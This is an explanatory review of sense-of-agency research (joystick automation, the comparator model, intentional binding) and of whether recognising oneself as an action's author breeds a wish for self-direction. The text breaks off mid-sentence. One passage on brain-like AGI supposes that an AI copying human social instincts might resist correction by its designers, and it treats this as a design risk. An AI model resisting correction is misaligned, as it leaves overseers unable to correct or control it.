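# Does modelling oneself as the author of one's actions lead to wanting self-direction?

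## What does it mean to model oneself as the author of one's actions?

The sense of agency is the feeling or judgment that one is causing an action or its effects. People normally sense that they caused a light to come on when they flipped the switch, but not when it came on by itself. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this capacity closely since about 2000, partly because it can fail. Some people with schizophrenia, for example, experience their own movements or thoughts as caused by an outside force.

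People also tend to want their own choices to decide what they do. Many dislike taking orders, and in experiments they will give up money to keep a decision for themselves. But being able to recognise actions as one's own may not lead to wanting to be in charge of them. Testing whether it does means separating several things that nearly always occur together in ordinary life.

A self-model is an agent's internal representation of its own body, states, abilities or actions. Authorship means being the source of an action or its effects. An agent models itself as an author when its self-model represents an action or effect as coming from itself. This model can be mistaken. For example, dice players who throw harder when they need a high number model themselves as the source of a result they do not control.

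### The joystick example

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes an experiment in which a computer sometimes took over some or all of a person's steering. Sixty adults, thirty in each of two rounds, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a white bar that drifted unpredictably across a screen. On some trials the cursor followed the joystick exactly. On others the computer shrank the gap between the cursor and the bar's centre by a fixed percentage. At 90% automation the cursor strayed a tenth as far as the player's own steering would have taken it, and at 100% it stayed on the centre whatever the player did. Nobody told the players about the help. After each trial they rated, from 1 to 7, how much control they had felt over the cursor and how well they thought they had performed.

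Actual control, meaning how much the cursor's movement depends on the player's, fell as automation rose, but players' sense of agency fell below its level under full manual control only at 95% automation and above. They reported more control with 33% help than with none, and at 80%, 85% and 90% their ratings did not differ detectably from those for full manual control. They rated their performance above the manual level at every level of automation, even when they were contributing nothing.

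Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had already found something similar with a cruder kind of help. Their seventeen students pressed two keys to turn a moving dot toward a square, and on half the trials the program ignored key presses that would have turned the dot the wrong way. The students felt more in control on those trials, even though the program was ignoring many of their commands. This effect appeared when the dot responded 400 or 700 milliseconds late, but not at 100 milliseconds, where the help also made no measurable difference to performance.

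Players seem to infer that they are in control from the fact that they are doing well. The brain also predicts the result of a movement and compares the prediction with what happens. Ueda and colleagues suggest that people rely on whichever cue is more reliable at the moment. Real control matters too. In the cursor experiment of *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, the sense of agency was stronger at every cursor speed when people had a larger share of real control.

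Ratings like these record a judgement of agency, the explicit belief "I did that". Psychologists distinguish this judgement from the feeling of agency, a low-level experience of control that doesn't require concepts. A seven-point scale can't show whether the feeling also changed.

Body ownership is the separate sense that a body or limb is one's own, whether or not one is moving it. If a motor in the joystick dragged the player's hand left and right, the player would still feel that the hand was theirs, but not that they were moving it. Conversely, players feel that they move the cursor, but nobody takes it for part of their body.

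*Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* (Abdulkarim, Guterstam and colleagues, 2023) used an illusion that separates body ownership from agency in the same way. Its 29 volunteers lay in a brain scanner with their right hand hidden and watched a gloved wooden hand whose index finger could rise and fall in step with their own. The wooden hand comes to feel like one's own if it lies in a natural position and its movements match the felt ones, even when an experimenter is pushing the finger up with a lever. Agency also requires matching movements, and the volunteer must make them, but it persists when the experimenter turns the wooden hand around by 180 degrees. The scans showed largely distinct patterns of brain activity for the two experiences, with some overlap in the premotor cortex, a region involved in preparing movements. An agent can therefore have a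 detailed model of its body without modelling itself as the author of its actions.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, separates agency over decisions, bodily movements and outcomes. When the computer corrects the joystick player's cursor, it takes over part of the outcome. When the motor drags the player's hand, it takes over the movement. If a voice in the player's headphones says "left, now right" and the player obeys, the player still fully controls the hand and the cursor, but someone else has decided where to go. Kong argues that researchers have overwhelmingly studied outcomes, have paid less attention to movements, and have rarely measured the experience of originating a decision. This gap matters because a wish to direct oneself is mainly about decisions, while much of the evidence on the sense of agency is about outcomes or movements.

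### Wanting to steer

To want self-direction is to value having one's own choices determine what one does, beyond the results this brings. In the joystick example, a simple test is to tell the player, truthfully, that the computer will track the target exactly as well as they would and that the pay is the same either way, then see whether they still prefer to steer.

A player who only wants a good score will be indifferent, and will hand over the joystick as soon as the computer is slightly better. Another player may want to keep it for what it secures, such as practice, or insurance against a computer failure. That player wants control as a means, and the preference should disappear once practice is useless and the computer is certain not to fail. In symbols:

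U(steer) − U(hand over) = ΔR + ΔB + w

Here U is how much the player values each option, ΔR is the difference in expected results, ΔB is the value of side benefits such as practice or insurance, and w is the strength of the wish for self-direction. When an experimenter sets ΔR and ΔB to zero, the player's choice shows whether w is positive. To measure w, the experimenter keeps ΔB at zero and improves the computer until the player has no preference about who steers. The computer's advantage in expected results then equals w.

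Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, measured preferences this way with a different task. In the half of the experiment about gains, fifty people chose between pairs of shapes, one of which paid £10 and the other nothing. The winning shape was random, so choosing for oneself was worth £5 on average. Participants could instead pay a computer advisor to choose, knowing its success rate and its fee. On average, they became indifferent between choosing and delegating only when the advisor's offer was worth £8.15, so they were giving up £3.15 to keep the choice. Some of this was overconfidence, but £2.50 remained after the researchers allowed for how skilled people believed they were.

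That remainder may not be w alone. The researchers hid the outcomes during this part of the experiment, so nobody could improve by choosing. This rules out practice as part of ΔB, but ΔB may still include other things. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that handing over a choice may seem more ambiguous than making it, in which case a dislike of ambiguity would look like a wish for self-direction. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* adds curiosity and the urge to explore as general alternatives to the idea that people value choice in itself. When the task uses a joystick, the fun of handling it is another possible explanation. A fair test would have the player move the joystick in both conditions and vary only who decides where the cursor goes.

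The wish, as defined here, is for actual control, which is different from wanting to feel in control. Ueda and colleagues' players reported about as much control at 90% automation as with no automation, but they did not know about the computer and had no chance to turn it off. Some might have objected if they had known, while others might have been content with the feeling of control.

### Independence and endorsement

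The word "autonomy" can mean independence, where nobody else directs what you do, or endorsement, where you stand behind what you do, whoever proposed it. Someone who willingly follows another person's directions has endorsement without independence. In self-determination theory, an influential account of motivation developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, autonomy means endorsement. Ryan and Deci (2022) describe autonomous action as willing, endorsed and chosen, and contrast it with controlled action, in which a person feels pushed by a reward, a threat or the need to protect their self-image.

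If a coach stood behind the joystick player and called out every turn, the player could have different reasons for obeying. *Building a Science of Motivated Persons* (Ryan, Deci and colleagues, 2021) places such reasons on a continuum from controlled to autonomous. A player who obeys only for the money is at the controlled end. One who obeys to avoid feeling guilty is close to that end, because the player is still acting under pressure, even though it comes from inside. A player who has come to accept that the coach's calls are worth following is relatively autonomous, and more so if following them fits the player's other values. A player who follows them because it is enjoyable is at the autonomous end.

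A person who willingly follows guidance therefore endorses what they do without being independent. Conversely, someone alone in the room who keeps steering only because giving up would be shameful is independent but not autonomous in Ryan and Deci's sense. Bradshaw and Ryan (2026), in *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, likewise distinguish autonomy from independence, freedom and individualism, which people commonly confuse with it.

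The distinction limits what the theory's evidence can show about self-direction. The theory holds that everyone has a basic need for autonomy, and a great deal of research links autonomous motivation to persistence and well-being. In one example cited by Ryan and colleagues, Chinese students on an English course planned their study time better and dropped out less when their motivation was more autonomous. But taking a course usually means following somebody else's plan, so people may need to endorse what they do without needing to decide it themselves.

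The theory grew partly out of the work of Richard de Charms, a psychologist who in 1968 distinguished people who experience themselves as the "origin" of their behaviour from people who feel like a "pawn". De Charms's pawn still acts intentionally. A player who resents every call from the coach still knows that they are the one moving the joystick, so a person can recognise a movement as their own and still feel controlled.

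The wish for self-direction is closer to a wish for independence, although people can choose to take guidance. A player who hires a coach and can dismiss the coach at any time still has the last word. A test of the wish should therefore specify whether the person can take back control.

### Three possible relations

One possible link between modelling oneself as the author of one's actions and wanting self-direction is that the modelling already includes caring about being the author. Registering an action as mine would then partly consist of having a stake in it, much as some philosophers think that even the minimal self, the simplest form of selfhood, involves concern for itself. A single clear case of an agent that fully models its authorship but is indifferent to it would refute this. A defender could always reply that such an agent does not really model its authorship, so the claim is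 only worth testing if we can identify the modelling without mentioning caring.

A weaker possibility is that modelling oneself as the author of one's actions causes the wish for self-direction, through learning or development, rather than containing it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose roughly this kind of mechanism. Situations in which people can choose are usually more rewarding than those in which they can't, so choice itself may come to feel rewarding. A learner that can distinguish its own actions from other events is in a good position to learn that association. If this is right, the sense of agency should develop before the wish, and an agent whose choices had never led to better results than other people's might not develop the wish at all.

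The remaining possibility is that caring has a separate source. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for this in general terms in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He holds that the cortex on its own can only learn to predict its inputs, which gives it a model of how things are but doesn't by itself make anything worth wanting. Motivation, in his view, comes directly or indirectly from innate drives centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. His example is MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward and would produce random moves forever if its reward were always zero. On this view, a person who models themselves as the cause of an action will care about that fact only if some drive makes it matter.

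The argument counts against inclusion, at least for anyone who accepts Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Byrnes acknowledges that not everyone accepts it. The argument is much weaker against causation, because although an agent needs some reward to want anything, the reward need not be for self-direction. Ordinary rewards such as food or approval might be enough if the agent's own choices have tended to get them.

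The difference matters in practice for brain-like AI, which is built on the brain's learning and motivation systems. It has a large learning algorithm and a reward function, the code that plays the part of innate drives. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes one route to a safe version, "social-instinct AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities). Its designers would copy human social instincts in the hope that the AI would care about people as people can care about each other. Humans who have those instincts also often resist direction, and a copy might resist correction by its designers. If the resistance comes from a separate drive, designers might be able to leave that drive out. If it grows out of the self-model, they would have to change how the AI learns about itself, or accept an AI that minds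 being directed.

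## How does the brain work out that it caused something?

The most influential answer is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the movement will feel and look like, then compares this prediction with the sensory feedback. If the two match, the person experiences the movement as their own doing. The neuroscientists Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert set out the best-known version in 2000.

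The comparator was a theory of perception and movement for decades before anyone used it to explain the sense of agency. It began with a problem about vision. When the eyes move, the image of the room slides across the retina, and the retina's signal alone can't show whether the eyes or the room moved. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, trace the solution to two 1950 papers, one by von Holst and Mittelstaedt and the other by Sperry. Both proposed that the brain uses its own motor signals to cancel the sensory effects of the body's movements. In 1978, Feinberg suggested that a fault in this kind of monitoring might leave people with schizophrenia unsure which movements are their own.

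### The steps of the model

Suppose the joystick player wants to move the cursor 10 cm to the right. An inverse model works backwards from this goal, or desired state, to a motor command that should achieve it, in this case a push of a certain strength. The brain sends the command to the arm and keeps a copy, called the efference copy. A forward model uses the copy to predict the result of the push. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, add that the brain has no direct access to the state of the body, so it estimates this from its commands, its predictions and sensory feedback.

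The brain can now make three comparisons:

- **Desired with predicted.** If the forward model predicts that the push will move the cursor only 9 cm, the brain can strengthen the command before any feedback arrives. Say the new prediction is 9.8 cm.
- **Desired with actual.** The cursor in fact moves 10.1 cm, so the player has missed the goal by 0.1 cm. A large miss would show that the inverse model needs to improve.
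- **Predicted with actual.** The cursor went 0.3 cm further than predicted. This is the comparison that is supposed to produce the sense of agency.

The last two can give very different results. Suppose the player pushes too weakly and the forward model predicts 7 cm, but a hidden computer carries the cursor to exactly 10 cm. The player has hit the goal, but the prediction is wrong by 3 cm.

Researchers have disagreed about which comparison matters. According to *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025), Frith's original version compared intentions with predicted results, before the action had any effect, and later versions compared predicted with actual results. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* describes a version in which generating a prediction gives a feeling of having initiated the movement, and a match between the prediction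 and the feedback gives a feeling of having produced it. One reason to separate the two feelings is Benjamin Libet's finding that people report starting to move about 80 milliseconds before they do, which a prediction can explain but feedback can't, because the movement hasn't happened yet.

### From mismatch to cause

Movements and senses are noisy, so the brain's predictions are almost never exactly right. The brain therefore has to decide how large a mismatch is too large. Researchers can model this decision as a probability calculation.

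Assume that when the player moves the cursor, the gap between the predicted and actual positions follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. When something else moves the cursor, it is equally likely to end up anywhere within a 20 cm range around the prediction. If e is the gap in centimetres and p is the probability of self-causation before seeing the result, then:

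P(self | e) = p·f(e) / [p·f(e) + (1 − p)/20]

Here f(e) is the height of the bell curve at e. With p = 0.5, a gap of 0.3 cm gives a probability of about 0.93 that the player caused the movement. A gap of 1 cm gives 0.68, and a gap of 3 cm gives almost zero. The two causes are equally likely at a gap of about 1.2 cm.

The answer also depends on what the player already believes and on how precise the forward model is:

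| Gap | SD 0.5 cm, even prior | SD 0.5 cm, prior of 0.9 for self | SD 2 cm, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 cm | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1 cm | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 3 cm | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two effects that matter for the evidence below. Prior belief makes the most difference when the mismatch is moderate, and an imprecise forward model makes people less sure that their own movements are theirs and more willing to accept other movements as their own.

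### Tickling and bent lines

People find it hard to tickle themselves because, according to the comparator model, the brain predicts the touch and turns down the sensation. *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999) tested this with two robots. Volunteers moved one robot with their left hand, and the other copied the movement by stroking their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch produced by a robot alone.

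The researchers then made the touch harder to predict. In some trials they delayed it by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and in others they rotated its direction by 30, 60 or 90 degrees relative to the hand's movement. The touch felt more tickly as the delay increased from zero to 200 milliseconds and as the rotation increased from zero to 90 degrees. The left hand made the same movement throughout, so the brain seems to weaken the feeling of the particular touch it expects, rather than dulling all sensation during movement.

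A brain-scanning study by the same group suggests that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, is a source of the prediction. In *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation*, Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (1999) scanned six people while either they or an experimenter moved a piece of foam against their palm. Areas that process touch responded less when people moved the foam themselves. Activity in the cerebellum also predicted activity in those areas, but only when people moved the foam themselves. The sample was very small, and a statistical relationship doesn't prove that one area controls the other.

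The tickling experiments are good evidence for a forward model, but weaker evidence that it produces the sense of agency. The delays changed how the touch felt, even though none of the volunteers noticed them. *Sensory suppression of brain responses to self-generated sounds* (Timm, Schönwiesner and colleagues, 2016) similarly found that the brain's response to self-made sounds was smaller whether or not people perceived themselves as the agent. So the brain can treat a sensation as self-produced without the person feeling that they caused it.

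Fourneret and Jeannerod found something similar for movement in 1998. Volunteers moved a computer mouse with their hand hidden while a line on a screen showed the direction of the movement. On some trials the computer bent the line away from the hand's path, so people had to move at an angle to draw a straight line. According to Carruthers's *The case for the comparator model* (2010), they managed this on every trial. They corrected for distortions of 5 and 10 degrees without being able to say that they were there, and reported a distortion only when it reached 15 degrees.

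In later experiments, Farrer and colleagues also found a threshold of about 15 degrees, though even at 25 degrees people sometimes mistook the distorted picture for an accurate one. Blakemore and colleagues conclude that people are largely unaware of mismatches as long as they achieve what they set out to do. The motor system can detect and correct a 10-degree error while the person still feels fully in control.

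### When the prediction fails

Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control, in which they feel that an outside force is producing their actions. One patient said of picking up a pen, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." Such patients usually make the movements they intend, so the delusion is not a response to unintended movements.

Blakemore and colleagues suggest that these patients are aware of their goal, their intention and the movement itself, but not of the predicted result. Without that prediction, they don't feel that they started the movement. They also feel the resulting sensations at full strength, as they would if someone else had moved their arm. A separate problem with forming beliefs then leads them to accept a strange explanation.

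Frith (2005), in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions*, reviews several findings that fit this account. Patients with delusions of control rate their own touch as just as intense as someone else's. They make few of the very fast corrections that people normally make before feedback arrives, and they are worse than healthy people at noticing when an experimenter has distorted the image of their hand. An imprecise forward model could produce this combination. The last column of the table gives an example, in which the player is less certain about movements they made and more accepting of ones they didn't make.

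But other findings show that the forward model must still work at least partly. Patients tighten their grip normally when they expect a collision, which requires prediction. In another experiment, people drew circles while a computer altered the speed of the dot that showed their movements. Patients adjusted their hand movements as well as other participants did, but were worse at noticing the change. The fault seems to affect conscious detection more than motor control.

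Failed prediction is also not enough to produce the delusion. Damage to the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, can impair people's predictions of their own movements, yet these patients don't report alien control. Most people with an anarchic hand, which grabs doorknobs or scribbles against their wishes, don't report it either. They typically say something is wrong with the hand.

Frith therefore adds a second part to the explanation. Early results suggested that people with schizophrenia show unusually strong intentional binding, a shortening of the reported time between an action and its effect. If that reflects an exaggerated sense that somebody is acting, a patient who doesn't feel in control might conclude that someone else is acting. Frith presented this as a proposal based on preliminary evidence. The proposal also implies that a model of motor control does not by itself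 explain the idea of an agent who makes things happen.

### Does the model explain the feeling or the judgement?

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen argued in 2008 that the comparator explains neither the feeling nor the judgement of agency. They proposed instead that the brain first produces the feeling by weighing several cues, including predictions, sensory feedback and the surrounding situation. It may then combine that feeling with beliefs and background knowledge to reach a judgement.

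Part of their case rests on experiments like the one with the bent line. People in these experiments didn't know what their hand was really doing but still felt that they were doing it, so the actual feedback seems unnecessary for the sense of agency. Carruthers replies that the model never required people to be aware of the feedback. The brain only has to represent the feedback and use it in the comparison. It must have been doing this, because people corrected their movements so accurately.

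Two patients, I.W. and G.L., are a harder test for the comparator model. After an infection, both lost their sense of touch and of where their limbs are, yet both feel that they control their bodies. Carruthers points out that they watch their movements, so they still have visual feedback to compare. When G.L. saw a video of her hand gestures, she said she had not felt in control of them at the time. This fits the model, but it is a single remark about gestures, and Carruthers acknowledges that it needs systematic testing.

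To defend the model, Carruthers has to adjust it differently for each awkward result, with no principle for predicting which version will apply. Carruthers still prefers it to the weighting account, arguing that an account with enough adjustable weights might fit any result and so be impossible to test. That was a fair worry in 2010, but researchers can make the weighting account testable by measuring how reliable each cue is and predicting its weight in advance, much as the formula above predicts how a less precise forward model would change the player's answer.

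### Movements and outside events

Christensen and Grünbaum raise a different objection. Feeling that you are lifting a finger is distinct from feeling that you made a doorbell ring. The comparator was first used to explain feedback from the body and eyes, and researchers have extended it to doorbells and cursors, often without noticing the change. The same finger movement can ring a bell or turn on a light, so a person can't predict which will happen from the motor command alone and must also know what the button does.

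Even for bodily movements, Christensen and Grünbaum think a simpler explanation works equally well: the motor command itself could produce the feeling of moving, without any comparison. They also argue that if a match between prediction and feedback were enough, an experimenter should be able to move someone's body for them and make the movement feel voluntary. They tried this in two experiments and failed. They acknowledge that a null result proves nothing and that their set-up may not have produced the required match. But defenders of the comparator still need to explain why the illusion is so hard to create.

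Newer evidence gives some support to the distinction between movements and outside events. Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, had forty people use a hidden lever to throw a virtual ball at a target. Each person made two throws in a row, and the computer altered either the picture of the throwing movement or the flight of the ball on one of the throws. People then chose the throw they had felt more control over and rated their confidence in that choice.

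On average, people's confidence was about equally informative whether the computer had altered the movement or the ball. But people whose confidence tracked their accuracy well in one condition were not especially likely to do so in the other, and their brain activity differed between the two, which suggests separate processes. The evidence is tentative because both of these findings came from exploratory analyses, and a missing correlation among forty people could reflect noisy measurements.

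### Inference after the fact

The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people infer they caused an action if they had a fitting thought just before it and can see no other likely cause. In this theory of apparent mental causation, which doesn't need motor prediction, the feeling of having willed the action is a conclusion about what happened, and it can be wrong.

In Wegner's "helping hands" experiment, participants looked in a mirror while someone hidden behind them reached forward, so that this person's arms appeared where their own would be. Participants reported more control over these arms when they heard each instruction before the arms carried it out. The participants had sent no command to the arms, so no efference copy could explain the difference. Carruthers argues that the comparator model can be adjusted to explain results like this one.

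The experiment shows that thoughts and context can raise people's ratings of control, but not that motor signals are unimportant when people actually move. In the formula, hearing the instruction could raise the prior probability of self-causation. Good performance may do the same for joystick players getting hidden help.

### Combining the cues

Another cue arises before the movement begins. People feel more in control when choosing what to do was easy. In *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues (2017) tested this with a game in which 23 students moved a cursor to catch some falling letters and avoid others. In some rounds, visual noise made the letters harder to see, and so made it harder to choose where to go. In others, the cursor did not follow the mouse accurately ("turbulence"). After each 30-second round, the students rated their control and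 their performance, each from 0 to 100.

Turbulence lowered ratings of control by about 50 points, while visual noise lowered them by only 6 on average. The noise lowered ratings by about 9 points when the cursor worked properly and by less than 3 when it didn't. Both effects remained when the researchers allowed for how well the students thought they had done, so poorer performance did not fully account for either.

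Turbulence pushed the cursor away from where the students wanted it, while the computer in Ueda and colleagues' joystick experiments moved it closer. This may explain why the computer's interference left ratings of control unchanged or even raised them. But help doesn't always preserve the feeling of control. In earlier versions of the letter game, targets sometimes vanished without being caught, and players reported less control even though they knew this improved their score. This is probably because a target that vanishes by itself has an obvious outside cause, whereas people can mistake a steadier cursor for their own good steering.

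The largest recent review supports a mixture of prediction and later inference. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (*Psychological Bulletin*, November 2025) combined 75 studies of temporal binding, which measure the perceived times of actions and their outcomes. People judged an action to have happened slightly later when it had an outcome, and this effect was larger for more voluntary actions. They judged an outcome to have happened earlier when an action caused it. This second effect was larger than the first, and it depended on whether the action was voluntary, the sense involved, the delay, and whether the outcome was pleasant or unpleasant.

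A separate analysis of 48 brain-imaging studies linked voluntary action to the cerebellum and to regions that prepare movements. It linked the pleasantness of outcomes to the caudate and putamen, deep structures involved in learning from reward, and delays to an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The paper proposes that the motor regions contribute to both timing effects and the other regions only to the shift in outcomes. But none of the imaging studies measured binding, so the evidence connecting these regions to it is indirect.

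*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* argues that the sense of agency comes from reducing prediction errors over time, and that a perfect match between prediction and outcome is not enough. People often feel their agency most strongly when an action is difficult, such as crossing rocky ground, where they keep meeting small surprises and correcting for them. The paper extends the idea to thinking, which the ordinary comparator model has trouble explaining because predicting that one will think something arguably already involves thinking it. This is a philosophical proposal, and it still needs experiments that could distinguish it from the comparator model.

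### What the mechanism leaves out

Two trials can both end with the cursor exactly on target, one because the player steered it there and the other because the computer did. Comparing the desired and actual positions gives zero error in both trials. Comparing the predicted and actual positions can distinguish them, but nothing in the model makes the first trial better than the second. The model's goal is a cursor position, and its other signals are used to correct movements, dampen expected sensations and identify causes.

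Whether an outcome is pleasant or unpleasant affects binding. This shows that the outcome's value can influence how people perceive their connection to it, which is different from caring about having caused it.

A drive to reduce prediction error would not supply the missing value either. A player could reduce the error by turning off the computer or by learning how it behaves. People can make this kind of adjustment. *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* reports that they quickly learn to expect a delay between their movement and the resulting touch. If a player learned to predict the computer's help perfectly, no error would remain, and the drive would give them no reason to turn the computer off.

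Giving this player a wish for self-direction would require adding something that makes self-directed trials more valuable, like the term w in the earlier equation. The comparator could not supply all the information this term needs, because it receives a goal and checks what follows from it but has no record of who chose the goal. When the player obeys the voice in the headphones, every movement still matches its prediction and registers as the player's own.

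## Does intentional binding measure the sense of agency?

Since 2002 many researchers have used intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between a voluntary action and its effect, as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. They prefer an indirect measure because people may make excuses or flatter themselves when they rate their own control. A good indirect measure might also detect a feeling of agency that people can't easily put into words. But researchers disagree about whether binding depends on intention, and many now use the more neutral name "temporal binding".

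### The original experiment

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, asked nine people to watch a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In one block of 40 trials, each person pressed a key whenever they liked and then reported where the hand had been when they pressed it. In another block, they heard a tone and reported where the hand had been when it sounded. These blocks served as baselines, because people misread the clock a little even when timing only one event.

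In the main blocks, the tone came 250 milliseconds after the key press, and people timed either the press or the tone. In one comparison condition, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made the person's hand twitch, and the tone followed the twitch. In the other, the researchers applied the pulse elsewhere on the head, where it made an audible click but caused no movement.

To calculate binding, the researchers subtracted each baseline error from the error in the main block. People reported a key press 6 ms late when it happened alone and 21 ms late when a tone followed, a shift of 15 ms towards the tone. They reported the tone 15 ms late when it came alone and 31 ms early when it followed their key press, a shift of 46 ms towards the press. Adding the two shifts gives the total binding:

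(21 − 6) + (15 + 31) = 61 ms

After correction for the baselines, the 250 ms gap had therefore shrunk to about 189 ms. The comparison conditions gave very different results:

| First event | Shift of first event | Shift of tone | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Forced twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

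Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific mechanism for binding intentional actions to their effects. They speculated that the lengthening of the perceived interval after a forced twitch helps people separate events they could not have caused.

A second experiment in the same paper fits this conclusion less well. Twelve students pressed a key and heard a tone 250, 450 or 650 ms later. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, they reported the tone 97, 35 and 11 ms earlier than at baseline, respectively. When the delay varied unpredictably, they reported it only 32 ms earlier at the shortest delay and slightly later at the other two. All the key presses were voluntary, so binding must depend heavily on something besides the intention to act.

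Many later experiments replaced the clock with interval estimation, in which people say how many milliseconds passed between the action and the outcome, or hold down a key for as long as they think the gap lasted. Researchers compare the average estimates in two conditions and treat the shorter one as showing more binding. This method is simpler, but researchers can't tell from it whether the perceived time of the action or of the outcome shifted, and the result depends on which comparison condition they choose.

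### Acting under orders

*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) reports evidence against the comparator model's prediction that someone who obeys an order to press a key will feel as much agency over the press as someone who chose to press it.

Sixty women took part in pairs, and the analysis included 58 of them. The women in each pair took turns as "agent" and "victim". On each trial, the agent pressed one of two keys. In one group, the first key moved 5p from the victim to the agent. In the other group, it gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent 5p. The second key did no harm and earned nothing. Either key triggered a tone after 200, 500 or 800 ms, and the agent estimated the delay.

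Agents first made 60 free choices while the experimenter looked away. For the next 60 trials, the experimenter stood beside them and told them which key to press. Their average estimate was 370 ms when they chose freely and 437 ms under orders. This difference did not depend on whether the agent had done any harm on that trial. Estimates under orders did not differ detectably from those in a control condition where the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down.

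A second experiment with twenty women, using only shocks, gave similar averages of 366 and 424.5 ms. The women rated their responsibility at 87% for free choices, 35% under orders and 18% when the experimenter moved their finger. An early brain response to the tone was smaller under orders than after free choices.

Caspar and colleagues suggest that people who obey orders may experience their actions as closer to passive movements than to fully voluntary ones. If so, losing self-direction weakens the sense of authorship. That would connect the two more closely than the comparator does, but it wouldn't show that feeling like an author makes people want to direct themselves.

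The design also allows other explanations. The free choices always came first, so that agents would not copy the experimenter's pattern of orders. Any drift in people's estimates over the session would therefore look like an effect of coercion. Being watched closely might also affect how people judge time.

A later draft from the same Brussels laboratory, Pech, Berry and Cleeremans's *The role of intentionality, predictability and their interactions*, makes this reading harder to defend. Students chose one of nine items on a screen, pressed the key for an item that the computer had marked, or watched the computer select one. A picture then appeared with a tone, and the researchers varied how often the picture matched the selected item.

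The students reported much more agency when they chose (61 out of 100) than when they followed the computer's instruction (30) or only watched (28). But their average time estimates, which are shorter when binding is stronger, were 394, 402 and 382 ms respectively. The evidence was inconclusive on whether binding differed between choosing and following instructions, and watching produced more binding than following instructions. Estimates were clearly shorter, at 373 ms, when the picture always matched the selection than when it matched a third or a ninth of the time.

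This experiment differed from the coercion experiment in that nobody hurt anyone and the order, a blue outline on a screen, was mild. The timing analysis also included only 29 students. Still, the result is a problem for the idea that binding reflects who made the decision. The students' ratings reflected this very clearly, perhaps partly because they were asked about their control over the selection.

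### Binding without intention

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, used virtual reality to remove the intention to act while keeping almost everything else the same. Volunteers wore a headset showing a virtual hand and a button. In one condition, they pressed the button by moving their own hand. In another, they kept still and watched the virtual hand press it while a device on their finger delivered the same touch. In a third, the button went down by itself. A tone followed each press, and the volunteers estimated the delay between the press and the tone.

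Binding was the same size whether the volunteers pressed the button or only watched the hand do it, and it was greater in both cases than when the button moved by itself. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by a member of the team, reports that a follow-up experiment confirmed that people felt more agency when they really moved, so the feeling of agency changed while binding did not. The team proposed that binding is a general effect of perceiving causes, in which two events seem closer together in time when the brain infers that they are causally connected.

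Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to replicate this result in three experiments with 26 people each, and failed every time. Shorter estimates mean more binding:

| Experiment | Real press | Replayed hand | Button alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each delay in its own block, standard hand recordings | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| Delays mixed, standard hand recordings | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
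| Delays mixed, each person's own hand recorded | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

They had suspected that people's guesses in the original experiment drifted towards the average delay, hiding a real difference. They presented each delay in its own block to reduce this drift, but this did not clearly work, and the difference also appeared when the delays were mixed, so their explanation failed. They now suggest that the original team's camera-based hand tracking may have been less precise, but they haven't tested this.

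Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention drives binding. Their results show that actually pressing the button affects binding, but people also feel their hand move when they press it, and they don't when the press is replayed. The experiment can't separate the effect of intention from the effect of feeling the movement.

Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, separated intention from movement by adding a passive condition. People pressed a key themselves, had an experimenter push their finger down on it, or heard a tone instead. Another tone followed each of these events, and people estimated the time between the two. A cross on the screen disappeared shortly before the first event, so that people could anticipate it equally well in all three conditions. The forced twitches in the 2002 study had come without warning,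 and the experimenters in Caspar and colleagues' study had deliberately made their finger pushes unpredictable.

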